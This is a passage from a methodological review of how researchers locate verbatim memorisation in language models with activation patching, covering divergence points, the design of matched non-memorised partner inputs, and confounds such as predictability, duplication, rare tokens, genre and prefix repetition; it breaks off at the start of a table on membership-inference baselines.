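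The score and the divergence point often pick out different tokens. At a divergence point, the model gives another token a higher probability, but exposure may still have raised the probability of the memorised one. If that probability is 0.15 under the target and 0.001 under the reference, $\omega_t$ is about 5, even though greedy decoding selects the other token. At "is" in the phone number example, the model continues the memorised text, but the score is close to zero. Computing $\omega_t$ at each divergence point would show whether the choice there depends much on exposure to the passage or is only between two common ways of continuing a sentence. The full stop after "weightlifter" may well be a choice of the second kind.

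### Is there a single divergence point?

The trimming procedure suggests a simple account of memorisation, in which the model generates freely until one token commits it to a stored passage, then reproduces that passage. Huang and colleagues tested whether the prefix up to that token controls everything that follows, as it would if this account were right.

They used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and continued its training on data that included new passages, until it could reproduce them. To test token $t$ of a continuation, they gave the model the prefix and the first $t - 1$ tokens of the continuation. They then replaced the residual stream at one layer and one prefix position with the value from a random Pile text, and checked whether the model still predicted the memorised token. Let $p_l$ be the share of replacements at location $l$ after which it did. The causal dependency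 score is then

$$c_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

so it reflects the most damaging location. Suppose that the memorised token survives 95% of the replacements at one location and 20% at another, with no location doing worse. The score is 0.8. A score near 0 means that no single replacement in the prefix makes much difference.

The published formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum. The maximum appears to be an error, because only the minimum gives the first token of the continuation a score of 1. Huang and colleagues state that this token always scores 1, because it depends directly on the final layer at the last prefix position.

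In 50 of the inserted passages, the share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the continuation went on. Many later tokens depended instead on nearby grammar, as a direct object depends on the verb before it. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer tokens. Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in 50 passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia had memorised in its original training. They conclude that a model may memorise only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest by ordinary prediction.

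A low score has two other possible causes. The experiment replaces one location at a time, so it can miss a cue that two tokens of the prefix both carry. The cue may also shift from the prefix to the continuation as the model writes. By the tenth token of the continuation, the nine memorised tokens before it might prompt it as effectively as the original prefix did. The tenth token would then still come from memory but no longer depend on the prefix. Replacing the prefix and the recent continuation together would help to distinguish these explanations.

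Even with these reservations, the results count against the idea that one token triggers the recall of a whole passage. The formula for $d$ also counts against it, because it picks out only the last position in the prefix where the model's top choice differs from the source, and there are usually earlier ones. For example, "weightlifter" is hard to predict from "Marek is a Polish", so the source probably had to supply that word too. The two branches after a divergence point can also continue with the same token. When Lasy and colleagues replaced the memorised token with the model's preferred one, the next token of the memorised text still ranked first in 13% of cases. This could happen with "competed in" and "competed at", since "the" often follows both.

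A divergence point is still useful for experiments because the choice of one token there has a large, measurable effect on what follows. But a component that affects this choice is not necessarily where the model stores the passage, or even where it first recognises it.

### Choices that move the divergence point

Greedy decoding makes the divergence point look sharper than it is. In one of Lasy and colleagues' datasets, the average logit at the divergence point was 13.02 for the predicted token and 11.66 for the memorised token. A gap of 1.36 makes the predicted token $e^{1.36} \approx 3.9$ times as probable as the memorised one. If the model sampled between only these two tokens, it would pick the memorised one about a fifth of the time, and would then usually continue the memorised text. Under sampling, the model could also leave the passage at a position where greedy decoding stays on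 it.

Since 1.36 is an average, some of the gaps must be smaller. At these near-ties, the rounding differences that can break a strict reproduction can also move the divergence point. Near-ties also make patching results look stronger than they are, because a patch that changes the logits only slightly may flip the top token, which would count as a full success if only flips were measured. Researchers should report the size of the gap at each divergence point and the change in the logits, as well as the number of flips.

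The prefix length limits where divergence points can occur. Every memorised passage has its divergence point at token 50 or earlier with a 50-token prefix, but at token 32 or earlier with a 32-token prefix, and passages that need more than 32 tokens of context never reach the trimming stage in the second case. Divergence points from studies using these two prefix lengths would therefore differ even if the models behaved identically.

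Trimming from the left instead measures how much recent context the model needs to produce the same continuation. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) identified a complication with this method by training models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and books. The book excerpts were 8,192 tokens long and filled the models' entire context window, the most text a model can process at once. Some excerpts appeared up to 128 times.

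The models recalled these excerpts best when the prefix started at the first token. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times. When Xu and colleagues took the prefix from slightly later in the excerpt, recall fell sharply. Longer prefixes recovered only part of the loss.

Removing tokens from the left of a prefix has the same effect as skipping the opening. If the model then stops reciting, the removed tokens may have carried important information, or the model may have lost the beginning of the text. This is probably less of a problem for passages from the Pile, because their copies likely appeared at many different positions in the training windows, whereas each of these excerpts always started at the first position.

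Changing the prompt in other ways can also make a model reproduce a memorised passage. Huang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-Neo 125M that researchers had altered to stop them from reproducing particular passages. For each passage, they tried about 1,000 variants of the original prompt, moving its start or end or replacing words with similar ones. With the best variant, the models reproduced on average 10 to 15 more tokens of the passage than with the original prompt. Some of this gain comes from taking the best of so many attempts. Still, a model that diverges from a passage after one prompt may continue it after a slightly different one, so the divergence point depends on the prompt as well as the passage.

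The threshold is the easiest choice to check. A researcher can compute $d$ from a single pass, run the BLEU search with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, and keep only the passages where all three give the same token.

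## Building the non-memorised partner

Besides a memorised text and a divergence point, patching requires a second input on which the model behaves differently. Researchers have used five designs for this input, listed here from the loosest match to the closest.

| Design | Same on both sides | Different | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated groups of texts | Training dataset and prefix length | Topic, wording, genre, predictability, memorisation | Do memorised texts differ from others on average? |
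| A memorised text and its nearest non-memorised neighbour | Roughly the topic and type of sentence | Names, details, often length | Why does the model choose one token here and another in a similar sentence? |
| A memorised prefix and a copy with one token changed | Every other token of the prefix | One token, and what the model computes from it | Which components use that token to continue the passage? |
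| One prefix followed by the memorised or the predicted token | The whole prefix | The last token | How does processing differ once the text has taken one branch or the other? |
| A memorised prefix with one activation from a random text | Every input token | One activation, and what the model computes from it | Does the next memorised token depend on anything at this location? |

### Unrelated groups

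Stoehr and colleagues compared GPT-Neo 125M's gradients on a batch of 50 memorised paragraphs with those on 50 non-memorised ones, without pairing individual paragraphs. This kind of comparison is easy to set up and can show that memorised texts differ from others on average, but the difference may have many causes. For example, the non-memorised paragraphs had larger gradients overall because the model gave them lower probability. The pattern of gradients across layers was more informative than their overall size.

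Unrelated groups are unsuitable for patching. The 17th token of a newsletter notice has no counterpart in a trademark notice, so copying an activation from one to the other changes everything the model has computed at that position.

### The decision dataset

Lasy and colleagues gave each memorised text its own partner. They built their decision dataset to find the components that choose the token leading into a memorised continuation. One side of each pair is a trimmed prefix, which stops one token short of the memorised path. The other side comes from a passage that the model does not reproduce. It stops at a point where the model's top choice happens to be the token that would have continued the memorised text. The paper prints two of these pairs:

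| Side | Input | Model's top token | Next token in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed prefix | Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer | "who" | full stop |
| Partner | Seong Nak-gun (born) is a South Korean sprinter | full stop | full stop |
| Trimmed prefix | József Farkas is a wrestler. He competed | "in" | "at" |
| Partner | Istvan Zsolt was a football referee. He officiated | "at" | "at" |

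The model predicts a full stop after "sprinter" but "who" after "fencer". Copying activations from the sprinter sentence into the fencer sentence can therefore show which components change the prediction from "who" to a full stop.

On these trimmed prefixes, the predicted token leads by the average of 1.36 logits mentioned earlier. On the partners, the memorised token leads by 4.32 logits. Replacing every activation would therefore shift the difference by 5.68 logits, so a researcher can express the effect of a single patch as a share of that total.

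To find similar partners, Lasy and colleagues computed an embedding of each text, a vector that summarises it, and took the closest non-memorised example. If $c$ is the trimmed prefix, $m$ its memorised token, $N$ the set of non-memorised inputs and $e$ the embedding, the partner is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in N,\ \text{top}(x) = m} \text{sim}(e(x), e(c))$$

where $\text{top}(x)$ is the model's top next token after $x$ and sim measures how close two embeddings are.

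The embeddings came from GPT-Neo itself, so the selection favours partners whose activations already resemble those of the trimmed prefix. This may hide part of what the experiment is meant to find. A separate embedding model would avoid the problem.

A near neighbour can still differ in several ways. The fencer and the sprinter have different names and sports. The wrestler and the referee also differ in tense and verb, and "officiated" may lead to "at" through ordinary grammar, a problem the next section discusses. The dataset covers a choice at the edge of recitation, because the model does not recite the memorised passage from either side of a decision pair. The trimmed prefix leads away from the passage, and the partner comes from a different text.

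### Changing one token of the prefix

A copy of the memorised prefix with one token changed has the same topic and almost the same wording as the original. Most standard circuit tasks use pairs like this. In one task from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the input is "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted version makes the subject singular, so a singular verb becomes correct.

Memorised text has no such obvious word to change, so Stoehr and colleagues relied on their random replacements. For each of 50 paragraphs, they took the prefix token whose replacement changed the continuation most. They patched activations at that position from the original prefix into the altered one, and vice versa, and measured the change in negative log-likelihood at the first generated token the replacement affected. This tests which components pass on the information the model needs from the changed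 token.

Patching between the prefixes in such a pair can only have an effect at or after the first changed token. In models like GPT-Neo, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. If the two prefixes first differ at token 30, their activations at the first 29 positions are identical, so patching there changes nothing. Patching with this pair would therefore miss a component that identifies the passage from its opening words, however important it was.

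### The branch dataset

Lasy and colleagues built their second dataset to compare a model that is already following a memorised passage with one that has left it. The two inputs share the same trimmed prefix and differ only in their last token, which is the memorised token in one and the token the model preferred in the other.

| Side | Input | Model's top token |
|---|---|---|
| With the memorised token | Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani field | "hockey" |
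| With the predicted token | Fazalur Rehman (born) is a Pakistani politician | "who" |
| With the memorised token | Marek is a Polish weightlifter. | "He" |
| With the predicted token | Marek is a Polish weightlifter who | "competed" |

The inputs match in length and topic, and each position has an exact counterpart. However, the changed tokens in one pair, "field" and "politician", give Rehman different occupations, while those in the other, the full stop and "who", change only the grammar of the sentence about Marek. Averaging over both kinds of pair mixes components that handle facts about a person with components that handle sentence structure.

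Because the inputs differ only at the end, activations at earlier positions are the same. Any component that identified Marek's biography from his name did so identically in both runs, so comparing them cannot locate it. The comparison can show how the model processes the final token, including how it uses the shared context from that position.

### Activations from random text

Huang and colleagues did not need to build a matching text, because their causal dependency score needs only activations from random Pile texts. They reasoned that a random token is extremely unlikely to have a similar representation, so if the model still predicts the memorised token with a random activation substituted at a location, the prediction did not depend on that location.

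If the prediction does change, it depended on something at that location, but it is harder to tell what that was. The replacement removes everything the activation represented, including the word's identity, its grammatical role and the topic of the text.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a similar issue with other replacement values. Suppose a model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name. If researchers replace the activations outside a circuit with zeros, the circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next. If they use average activations from similar sentences, the averages already contain that information, and the circuit only has to select the right name. Averages over other biographies would similarly preserve the genre of a memorised biography but remove the details of the person.

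### What "clean" means in each dataset

The labels "clean" and "corrupted" change places between Lasy and colleagues' two datasets. In the decision dataset, the clean input is the trimmed prefix, from which the model leaves the memorised text. In the branch dataset, the clean input is the one that includes the memorised token. Noising and denoising therefore have opposite effects on memorisation:

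| Dataset | Clean input leads to | Corrupted input leads to | Noising tests for | Denoising tests for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The predicted token | The memorised token | Promoting the memorised token | Restoring the predicted token |
| Branch | The memorised continuation | A different continuation | Stopping the memorised continuation | Bringing it back |

The two are easy to confuse. Lasy and colleagues describe denoising in the decision dataset as removing memorisation in the summary of their experiments, but as inducing it at one point in the main text. Their metric, which rises with the logit of the predicted token, fits only the first description. Anyone who reports results from such pairs should state the direction of patching and which token the patch is supposed to promote.

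### Equal lengths and aligned positions

Patching between two texts works only if their token positions line up. If the fencer's name took five tokens and the sprinter's took six, every later word would be shifted by one position, and patching would replace the activation for "fencer" with the one for "Korean". This would compare a noun with an adjective, whether or not either text was memorised.

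Attribution patching, the fast approximation that Lasy and colleagues use, has the same requirement. It estimates the effect of a patch at position $t$ from

$$(a'_t - a_t) \cdot g_t$$

where $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the activations in the two runs and $g_t$ measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, explain, this subtraction makes sense only if the inputs have the same number of tokens and the same target position. By default, their software drops pairs that do not match. It can also add neutral tokens to the shorter input, but they warn that padding can produce spurious scores. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) likewise excludes pairs of unequal length, and limits patching to kinds of change that normally preserve it, such as replacing a word.

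Matching total length isn't always enough, because two 20-token biographies could still differ in the lengths of their names and descriptions. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt, applies the stricter rule that an example's input and output must each keep the same number of tokens. For the biographies, that would mean matching the lengths of the name, the birth details and the description separately.

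The branch dataset satisfies these conditions automatically. The decision dataset may not, because texts with similar embeddings can differ in length, and Lasy and colleagues give no rule for matching lengths. Changing the formula for $x^*$ to require that $x$ and $c$ have the same number of tokens would fix the total length, but would exclude some of the nearest neighbours.

Researchers who need to keep those pairs can align labelled spans instead of single tokens. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) treat "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another as the same unit, the subject. They calculate scores at the actual token positions and sum them within each span, so they can combine results from texts of different lengths. Wikipedia biographies share a common structure, so they would suit this method better than a newsletter notice,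 which has fewer natural counterparts.

Adding up scores can also hide effects. If a connection between two components has a large positive score at one token and an equally large negative score at another, the total is zero. Haklay and colleagues tested how much this matters when summing over all positions, using GPT-2 small on a task about choosing the right name. They ranked the connections with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% differed between the rankings, compared with 3.9% between different subsets of the data. Spans reduce the problem, but scores can still cancel within a span.

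### Fluent partners

If the partner makes no sense to the model, the pair differs in more than memorisation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key word with a similar one of equal token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key word. They patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts of this kind. The strongest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with similar words, and noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that was hardly visible with similar words.

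A second experiment suggests that the noise disrupted the model's normal processing. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small normally direct 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between "Mary" (26%) and "John" (21%). When they instead replaced that "John" with "Mary", the right answer became "John", and the heads shifted their attention to that name as they would in any valid sentence. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words with similar ones, and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

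The random tokens that Stoehr and colleagues used fall between these methods. Each is a real token but usually doesn't fit the sentence. After one such replacement, the model continued the notice about Washington headlines with a plausible description of the newsletter, but it continued the baseball trademark notice with near-nonsense about "the Koehlers". Patching between the original baseball notice and its altered version would therefore compare recitation with incoherent output.

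Huang and colleagues made prompt variants by asking ChatGPT for about ten similar words for each word, a method that can supply more natural replacements. Many of these variants will not stop the model from reciting the passage, but they are useful for comparison. If, for example, one synonym for "email" stops the recitation and another does not, patching from each into the original prefix would help separate the effect of losing the passage from the effect of changing the word.

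Seth and colleagues make a related distinction between changes that alter the answer and changes that preserve it. They use answer-altering changes to find a circuit and both kinds to test whether it is robust. An answer-preserving pair gives attribution patching no useful contrast, so their software warns about pairs whose two sides are the same.

### Several partners for each text

A single partner differs from the memorised text in ways unrelated to memorisation. If the only partner for the fencer is a sprinter, a component that distinguishes the two sports can look like a memorisation component. Adding partners about a judoka and a swimmer would make this less likely. Averaging the results for each memorised text before averaging across texts would stop texts with many partners from dominating the overall average.

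Researchers can create additional partners systematically. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in code, replaced a single opening bracket with a token containing two. It varied the position of this change, and sometimes also changed a number, to produce many candidate partners for each prompt. The equivalent for a memorised prefix would be to change different words one at a time and keep the changes that stop the recitation. Each word tests a different cue, so the results should also be reported separately for each position.

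Different partner sets can produce different circuits even when the underlying mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task and varied only how common the input tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections, but circuits found with one frequency range generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits for most frequency ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

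Token frequency matters for memorised text because names and other rare tokens are common in it. If two sets of partners contain tokens of different frequency, they may produce different circuits even if the model uses the same computation. A researcher should test each circuit on both sets before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

### Checking behaviour before patching

A pair is useful only if the model behaves as intended on both inputs. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate model behaviour, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) advise checking that a model performs the task well on both the original and the altered inputs. For memorised text, the equivalent check is that the memorised token ranks first for the memorised text but not for its partner.

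Lasy and colleagues report how often this happened in the branch dataset and in similar sets built from other parts of the Pile. The middle columns below show how often the next token of the memorised text ranked first. The last column, calculated from those figures, gives the range of pairs that could have shown the intended contrast.

| Source | After the memorised token | After the predicted token | Pairs with the intended contrast |
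|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 97% | 13% | 84–87% |
| GitHub code | 78% | 10% | 68–78% |
| Enron emails | 86% | 20% | 67–80% |
| Common Crawl web pages | 91% | 5% | 85–91% |

The lower end of each range is the difference between the middle columns. For GitHub, if the memorised token ranked first in 78% of cases on one side and 10% on the other, at least 68% of the pairs showed the contrast. The upper end comes from whichever side failed more often. Up to a third of the code and email pairs may therefore have shown no contrast between memorised and non-memorised behaviour at the measured token. Removing them before patching would make the domains easier to compare.

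The pairs from other domains also serve to test components on data that was not used to find them. Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set for their name task, with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Lasy and colleagues found their circuits on Wikipedia and tested them on branch pairs from code, emails and web pages, but lacked the computing resources to do the same for the decision dataset. For memorised text, a held-out set should also exclude near-copies of the passages used for discovery, such as the same newsletter notice with different spacing.

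### The cost of a close match

Making the two inputs more similar removes alternative explanations, but it also reduces what the experiment can find. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the sentence about John and Mary, the results depended heavily on which words they changed. When they changed only the second "John", which mainly tests how the model chooses between the two names, patching found just one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", which tests how the model handles the names themselves, almost every version of the method found all three.

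If patching with the pair about Marek identifies a component, differences in topic, length or the person's name cannot explain the result, but the component may only distinguish a full stop from "who". The pair about the fencer and the sprinter could also reveal components that respond to a familiar name, but it would mix them with components that respond to any change of name.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to explore what individual components do, and a wide range of changes to confirm a proposed circuit. For memorised text, a researcher could start with branch pairs and single-word changes, then use aligned neighbours to vary the rest of the sentence. A component that matters only when a full stop replaces "who" is probably involved in punctuation. One that also matters when the name changes, across many passages and partners, is more likely to be involved in memorisation.

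## Differences that can pass for memorisation

A pair that meets every requirement for patching can still mislead, because memorised passages tend to differ from other text in several ways at once. Many are easy to predict, heavily duplicated or made up of computer code. Any such difference is a confound if it could produce the same experimental result as memorisation. Patching would then identify a component that behaves differently on the two inputs for a reason other than memorisation.

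### Predictability

A model usually recites a memorised passage with high confidence, so comparing memorised with non-memorised text also compares confident with uncertain predictions. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro took 20,000 passages that Pythia-2.8B had memorised and another 20,000 from the same training data whose continuations it did not reproduce exactly. Across the generated positions, the gap between the two highest logits averaged 8.79 on the memorised passages and 2.01 on the others.

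Some of that confidence may have little to do with memory. Eichin and colleagues tracked passages that the finished Pythia-1B reproduces even though they occur at most five times in its training data. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the model already predicted these passages better than passages it never learned to reproduce. If a passage's five copies fall at random points in training, there is only about a 3% chance that the model has seen any of them by then. So most of this early difference must come from something else, such as easier wording or near-copies elsewhere in the data.

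A component that sharpens any confident prediction could be mistaken for a memorisation component. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that attention heads in Pythia-2.8B put more than 95% of their attention on a single position 1.4 times as often in memorised passages as in others. The same pattern might appear when the model copies a name or closes a bracket.

Their main experiment removed attention heads. They gave each head $h$ an on-off gate, kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to minimise

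$$\max(0,\; L_\text{gated} - L_\text{original}) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ lies between 0 and 1. A head stays on if this value is above 0.5. The first term penalises pruning that makes the model predict worse than the original, and the second penalises every head left on. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random and averaged the results over five random selections. These are the results with 32-token prefixes:

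| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity: original / targeted / random | Passages reproduced: original / targeted / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 / 7.32 / 18.30 | 20,000 / 2,875 / 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 / 6.73 / 17.20 | 20,000 / 3,500 / 4,751 |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 / 9.16 / 146.82 | 5,540 / 473 / 330 |

Random and targeted pruning both stopped most of the recitation, but only random pruning damaged ordinary prediction, so the choice of heads mattered much more for perplexity than for recitation. With 50-token prefixes, Pythia-2.8B reproduced 4,661 passages after random pruning and 4,770 after targeted pruning. The Pythia results are safer to rely on than the GPT-2-XL results, because the paper reports identical random-pruning counts for GPT-2-XL in two experiments that removed different numbers of heads, which looks like a copying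 error.

Targeted pruning cut Pythia-2.8B's average margin from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised passages, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on non-memorised ones. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that pruning acts selectively on the mechanism behind memorisation. Another possibility is that the margin on memorised passages fell more because it was larger to begin with. Shrinking both margins by the same proportion would not explain the result, since it would have left the non-memorised margin at about 0.82.

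The top-two margin is a poor measure of damage to uncertain predictions. It compares the two highest-scoring tokens, whichever they are, so it can never fall below zero and can stay the same when the prediction changes. If "in" leads "at" by 2 before pruning and "at" leads "in" by 2 afterwards, the margin is 2 both times. Pruning that changed the order of the top tokens in uncertain predictions and weakened all confident predictions could produce much the same average margins, whether or not the confidence came from memory.

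Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave to future work a comparison with non-memorised text that is equally predictable. Such a comparison could use positions in non-memorised text where the margin is also about 8.8, such as the last word of a set phrase. If pruning also cut those margins to about 3.6, it would be weakening confident predictions in general. Tracking the same two tokens before and after pruning would also help, because the margin would then turn negative if their order reversed.

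Whole-passage scores have the same problem. *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) altered the prefixes of Pythia passages and scored the output by the two-token runs it shared with the source. Scores fell by 0.6 for memorised passages and by 0.01 for non-memorised ones. But a passage counted as memorised only if it scored above 0.5, so the score of a non-memorised passage could not have fallen by 0.6.

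By contrast, Stoehr and colleagues found that altering the prefix disrupted non-memorised passages more than memorised ones. They apparently compared each new output with the model's original output, so both groups started with the same score of 50 matching tokens. This comparison is fairer, and the different baselines may explain much of the disagreement.

Researchers should match the predictability of the prefix and the continuation separately. In regressions by Prashanth and colleagues, memorised text tended to have a predictable continuation but an unpredictable prefix, except where it followed a simple pattern. They suggest that an unusual prefix often identifies a single continuation in the training data. Matching on the average perplexity of the whole passage could hide both differences. However, it is not settled whether memorised text has less predictable prefixes, since the paper's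 introduction links heavily duplicated memorised text to predictable ones.

In artificial languages, researchers can calculate predictability exactly. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a known grammar and a measure on which a naive model scores 0 bits and a model with perfect knowledge of the grammar scores −14.51 bits. A model that scores below −14.51 bits on familiar sequences must have learned something about those particular sequences. Natural text has no such limit, so researchers have to estimate predictability with another model.

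### Identity of the next token

One decision pair from Lasy and colleagues is about a fencer and a sprinter. The model continues the fencer's prefix with "who", while the memorised token is a full stop. However, the full stop comes from the partner text, which the model does not reproduce. Lasy and colleagues chose partners whose outputs were as different as possible from memorised text, as measured by BLEU score.

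A patch from the sprinter to the fencer may therefore transfer only a preference for a full stop. This is an inference from the design, and the paper does not test it. The metric is the logit of the memorised token, sometimes minus that of the predicted token, so it cannot distinguish this preference from recall. Letting the model continue after the patch would not distinguish them either. Adding the full stop to such a prefix is enough to put the model back on the memorised path, so any component that produces a full stop would appear to trigger recall.

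The false location would be a set of components that promote punctuation, or that choose a preposition in the pair where "officiated" leads to "at". Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may be artefacts of how they built the datasets. Three controls would test for this:

- **Use two non-memorised texts.** Pair a biography that leads to a full stop with one that leads to "who", neither of them memorised. If the circuit switches the token just as well here, it is not specific to memorisation.
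- **Reverse the tokens.** Include pairs in which "who" is the memorised token and the full stop is the predicted one. A punctuation component will promote the full stop in both sets, but a memorisation component should promote whichever token is memorised.
- **Measure a later token.** Add a full stop to both the memorised prefix and its partner, then compare the two at a later detail that only the memorised passage determines, such as the year of a competition.

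The third control is the most demanding because both inputs end in the same token. With this control, the experiment tests how the model continues a recitation, not how it starts one, so it complements the first two controls.

### Duplication in the training data

Models memorise duplicated passages more readily, so a random memorised passage will usually have more copies in the training data than a random non-memorised one. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method in which a setting, α, increases the pressure to memorise. Even with α at 0, the average loss on the second part of a sequence was 32.40 for frequent sequences and 36.76 for rare ones of the same length. Raising α to 0.8 lowered the loss by 7.07 on rare sequences and 5.19 on frequent ones, but the loss on rare sequences was still higher.

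If duplication differs between the two sides, researchers may locate components that respond to any familiar text, including text the model cannot recite. Eichin and colleagues controlled for this with four groups of 32 passages:

| | Up to five occurrences | More than five occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced by the final model | Recollected | Recited |
| Not reproduced | Control | Duplicated control |

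An appendix gives "up to five" for both control groups, but the main text shows this is a misprint. The researchers filtered out code, repetitive text and passages with more than five digits.

At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step that included the passage and measured how closely the resulting weight change aligned with the change that would most reduce the loss on that passage. For most of the later training, this alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. The duplicated controls scored about the same as the other controls, which suggests that duplication alone does not raise the alignment.

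Training on other data tends to erase recited passages, but it had little average effect on the duplicated controls. Without these controls, the erasure could have looked like a general property of repeated text.

The match is still loose, since a passage with six copies and one with thousands fall in the same column. Matching on the logarithm of the count would be tighter, although Prashanth and colleagues found that additional copies made little difference beyond the threshold. A second match could use their counts of near-copies, which they made by comparing embeddings and then checking the edit distance between prefixes.

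Matching for duplication does not remove the difference in predictability. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used only the model's loss distinguished Eichin and colleagues' reproduced passages from the controls with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

### Rare tokens

Memorised notices often contain distinctive words such as brand names. This matters for the best-known localisation result in the field, which singled out head 2 in layer 1 of GPT-Neo 125M. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens in each prefix from rarest to most common and measured how strongly each head attended to them as the model generated the first new token. For this head, the correlation between attention and token frequency was −0.97. In the notice about Washington headlines, it attended to words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email".

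Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. But they calculated the correlation over all their paragraphs, most of which the model had not memorised, so the head seems to attend to rare words in general. The head also stood out when they looked for the weights they could change to reduce recitation most while preserving other output, which links it to memorisation more directly. Even so, if the memorised side of a comparison has more rare words, a head that processes rare words will stand out whether or not it retrieves anything.

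One test is to replace "Washington" with an equally rare place name that stops the recitation. If the head attends just as strongly to the new name, its attention reflects rarity, and any role the head has in recall must depend on what it copies from that position. A second test is to remove the head and measure the effect on non-memorised passages with equally rare words at the same positions.

Adjusting for token frequency with a single regression slope would be unreliable. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang and colleagues found that as average token frequency rose from 0 to 8 on their scale, memorised passages' scores in Pythia 12B fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Non-memorised passages' scores fell from 0.15 to 0.05, then rose to 0.4. Splitting the passages by score probably explains part of this contrast, but no single slope fits both groups. The effect also depends on duplication, since Prashanth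 and colleagues found that rare tokens made memorisation less likely among passages with few copies. Matching passages directly on the frequency and position of their rarest tokens avoids assuming a shape for the relationship between frequency and memorisation.

### Genre and template

Much memorised text is code and much other text is prose, so comparing memorised text with other text can locate components that process code. Code and prose differ clearly in their attention patterns. *Guess or Recall?* found that line breaks receive attention from many later tokens, probably because they help the model keep track of its position in a text. Of the four-category divisions it tested, the one that classifiers could best recognise from attention weights had a separate category for code.

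These differences will probably make memorisation appear to be in the lower layers, where models handle much of the regular syntax of code. Neither filtering by keyword nor separating out templates that a model can complete without having memorised them is enough to prevent this, because a genuinely memorised licence still has the vocabulary and layout of a licence.

The partner should therefore come from the same genre and, if possible, follow the same template. For the baseball trademark notice, a researcher could write a notice for an invented cricket league, with the same clauses in the same order. A component that matters equally for both notices probably handles trademark notices in general. For code, the partner could be a function from another project, written in the same language with the same indentation.

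Drawing both sides from one source is simpler, as Lasy and colleagues did with only Wikipedia, but the result may then apply only to that source. Repeating the matched comparison for code, notices and prose, and reporting each result separately, would show whether the location is the same across genres.

### Repetition inside the prefix

Even when a model has memorised a passage, it can sometimes copy part of the continuation from the prefix. In the sign-up notice from *The Nation*, for example, the 50-token prefix includes the phrase "three actions in your inbox every week" and ends by repeating the words that led up to it. The memorised continuation starts with the same phrase, so the model could produce the first few tokens by copying them from the prefix, without having memorised the notice.

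Patching at the first generated token could then locate heads that copy earlier text. Such copying may have affected one of Stoehr and colleagues' examples. After they replaced one token of its prefix at random, the model wrote "03" instead of "three actions". That output would be odd unless the replacement token was "03" and the model copied it, but the paper does not print the altered prefix.

*Guess or Recall?* found a recognisable sign of copying in Pythia 12B, where diagonal lines in the attention patterns of layers 6 to 9 link repeated passages to their earlier copies. A lot of repetition in the memorised set could therefore make the lower layers seem responsible for memorisation, even if recall from memory depended on later ones.

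To test for copying, a researcher can replace the repeated phrase in the prefix with a new one, such as "five recipes in your letterbox each morning". If the model then continues with the new phrase, it is copying. The researcher can also measure a later token, such as one in "Thank you for signing up". That phrase does not occur in this notice's prefix, so the model cannot copy it from there. In comparisons between groups, the memorised and non-memorised passages should have the same overlap between prefix and continuation and the same distance between repeated phrases.

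### Date and source

Some comparisons pair memorised text from the training data with text from after the training cutoff. The two sets then differ in date and often in collection method. Research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, shows how serious a problem these differences can be.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets of members and non-members. They built classifiers that never consulted a language model. Some extracted dates, some used the words in a text without regard to order, and some looked for short strings that were much more common among members. On all eight datasets, these did better than the best published method that did consult a model. Five of the results were:

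| Dataset | Measure | Best method using a model | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
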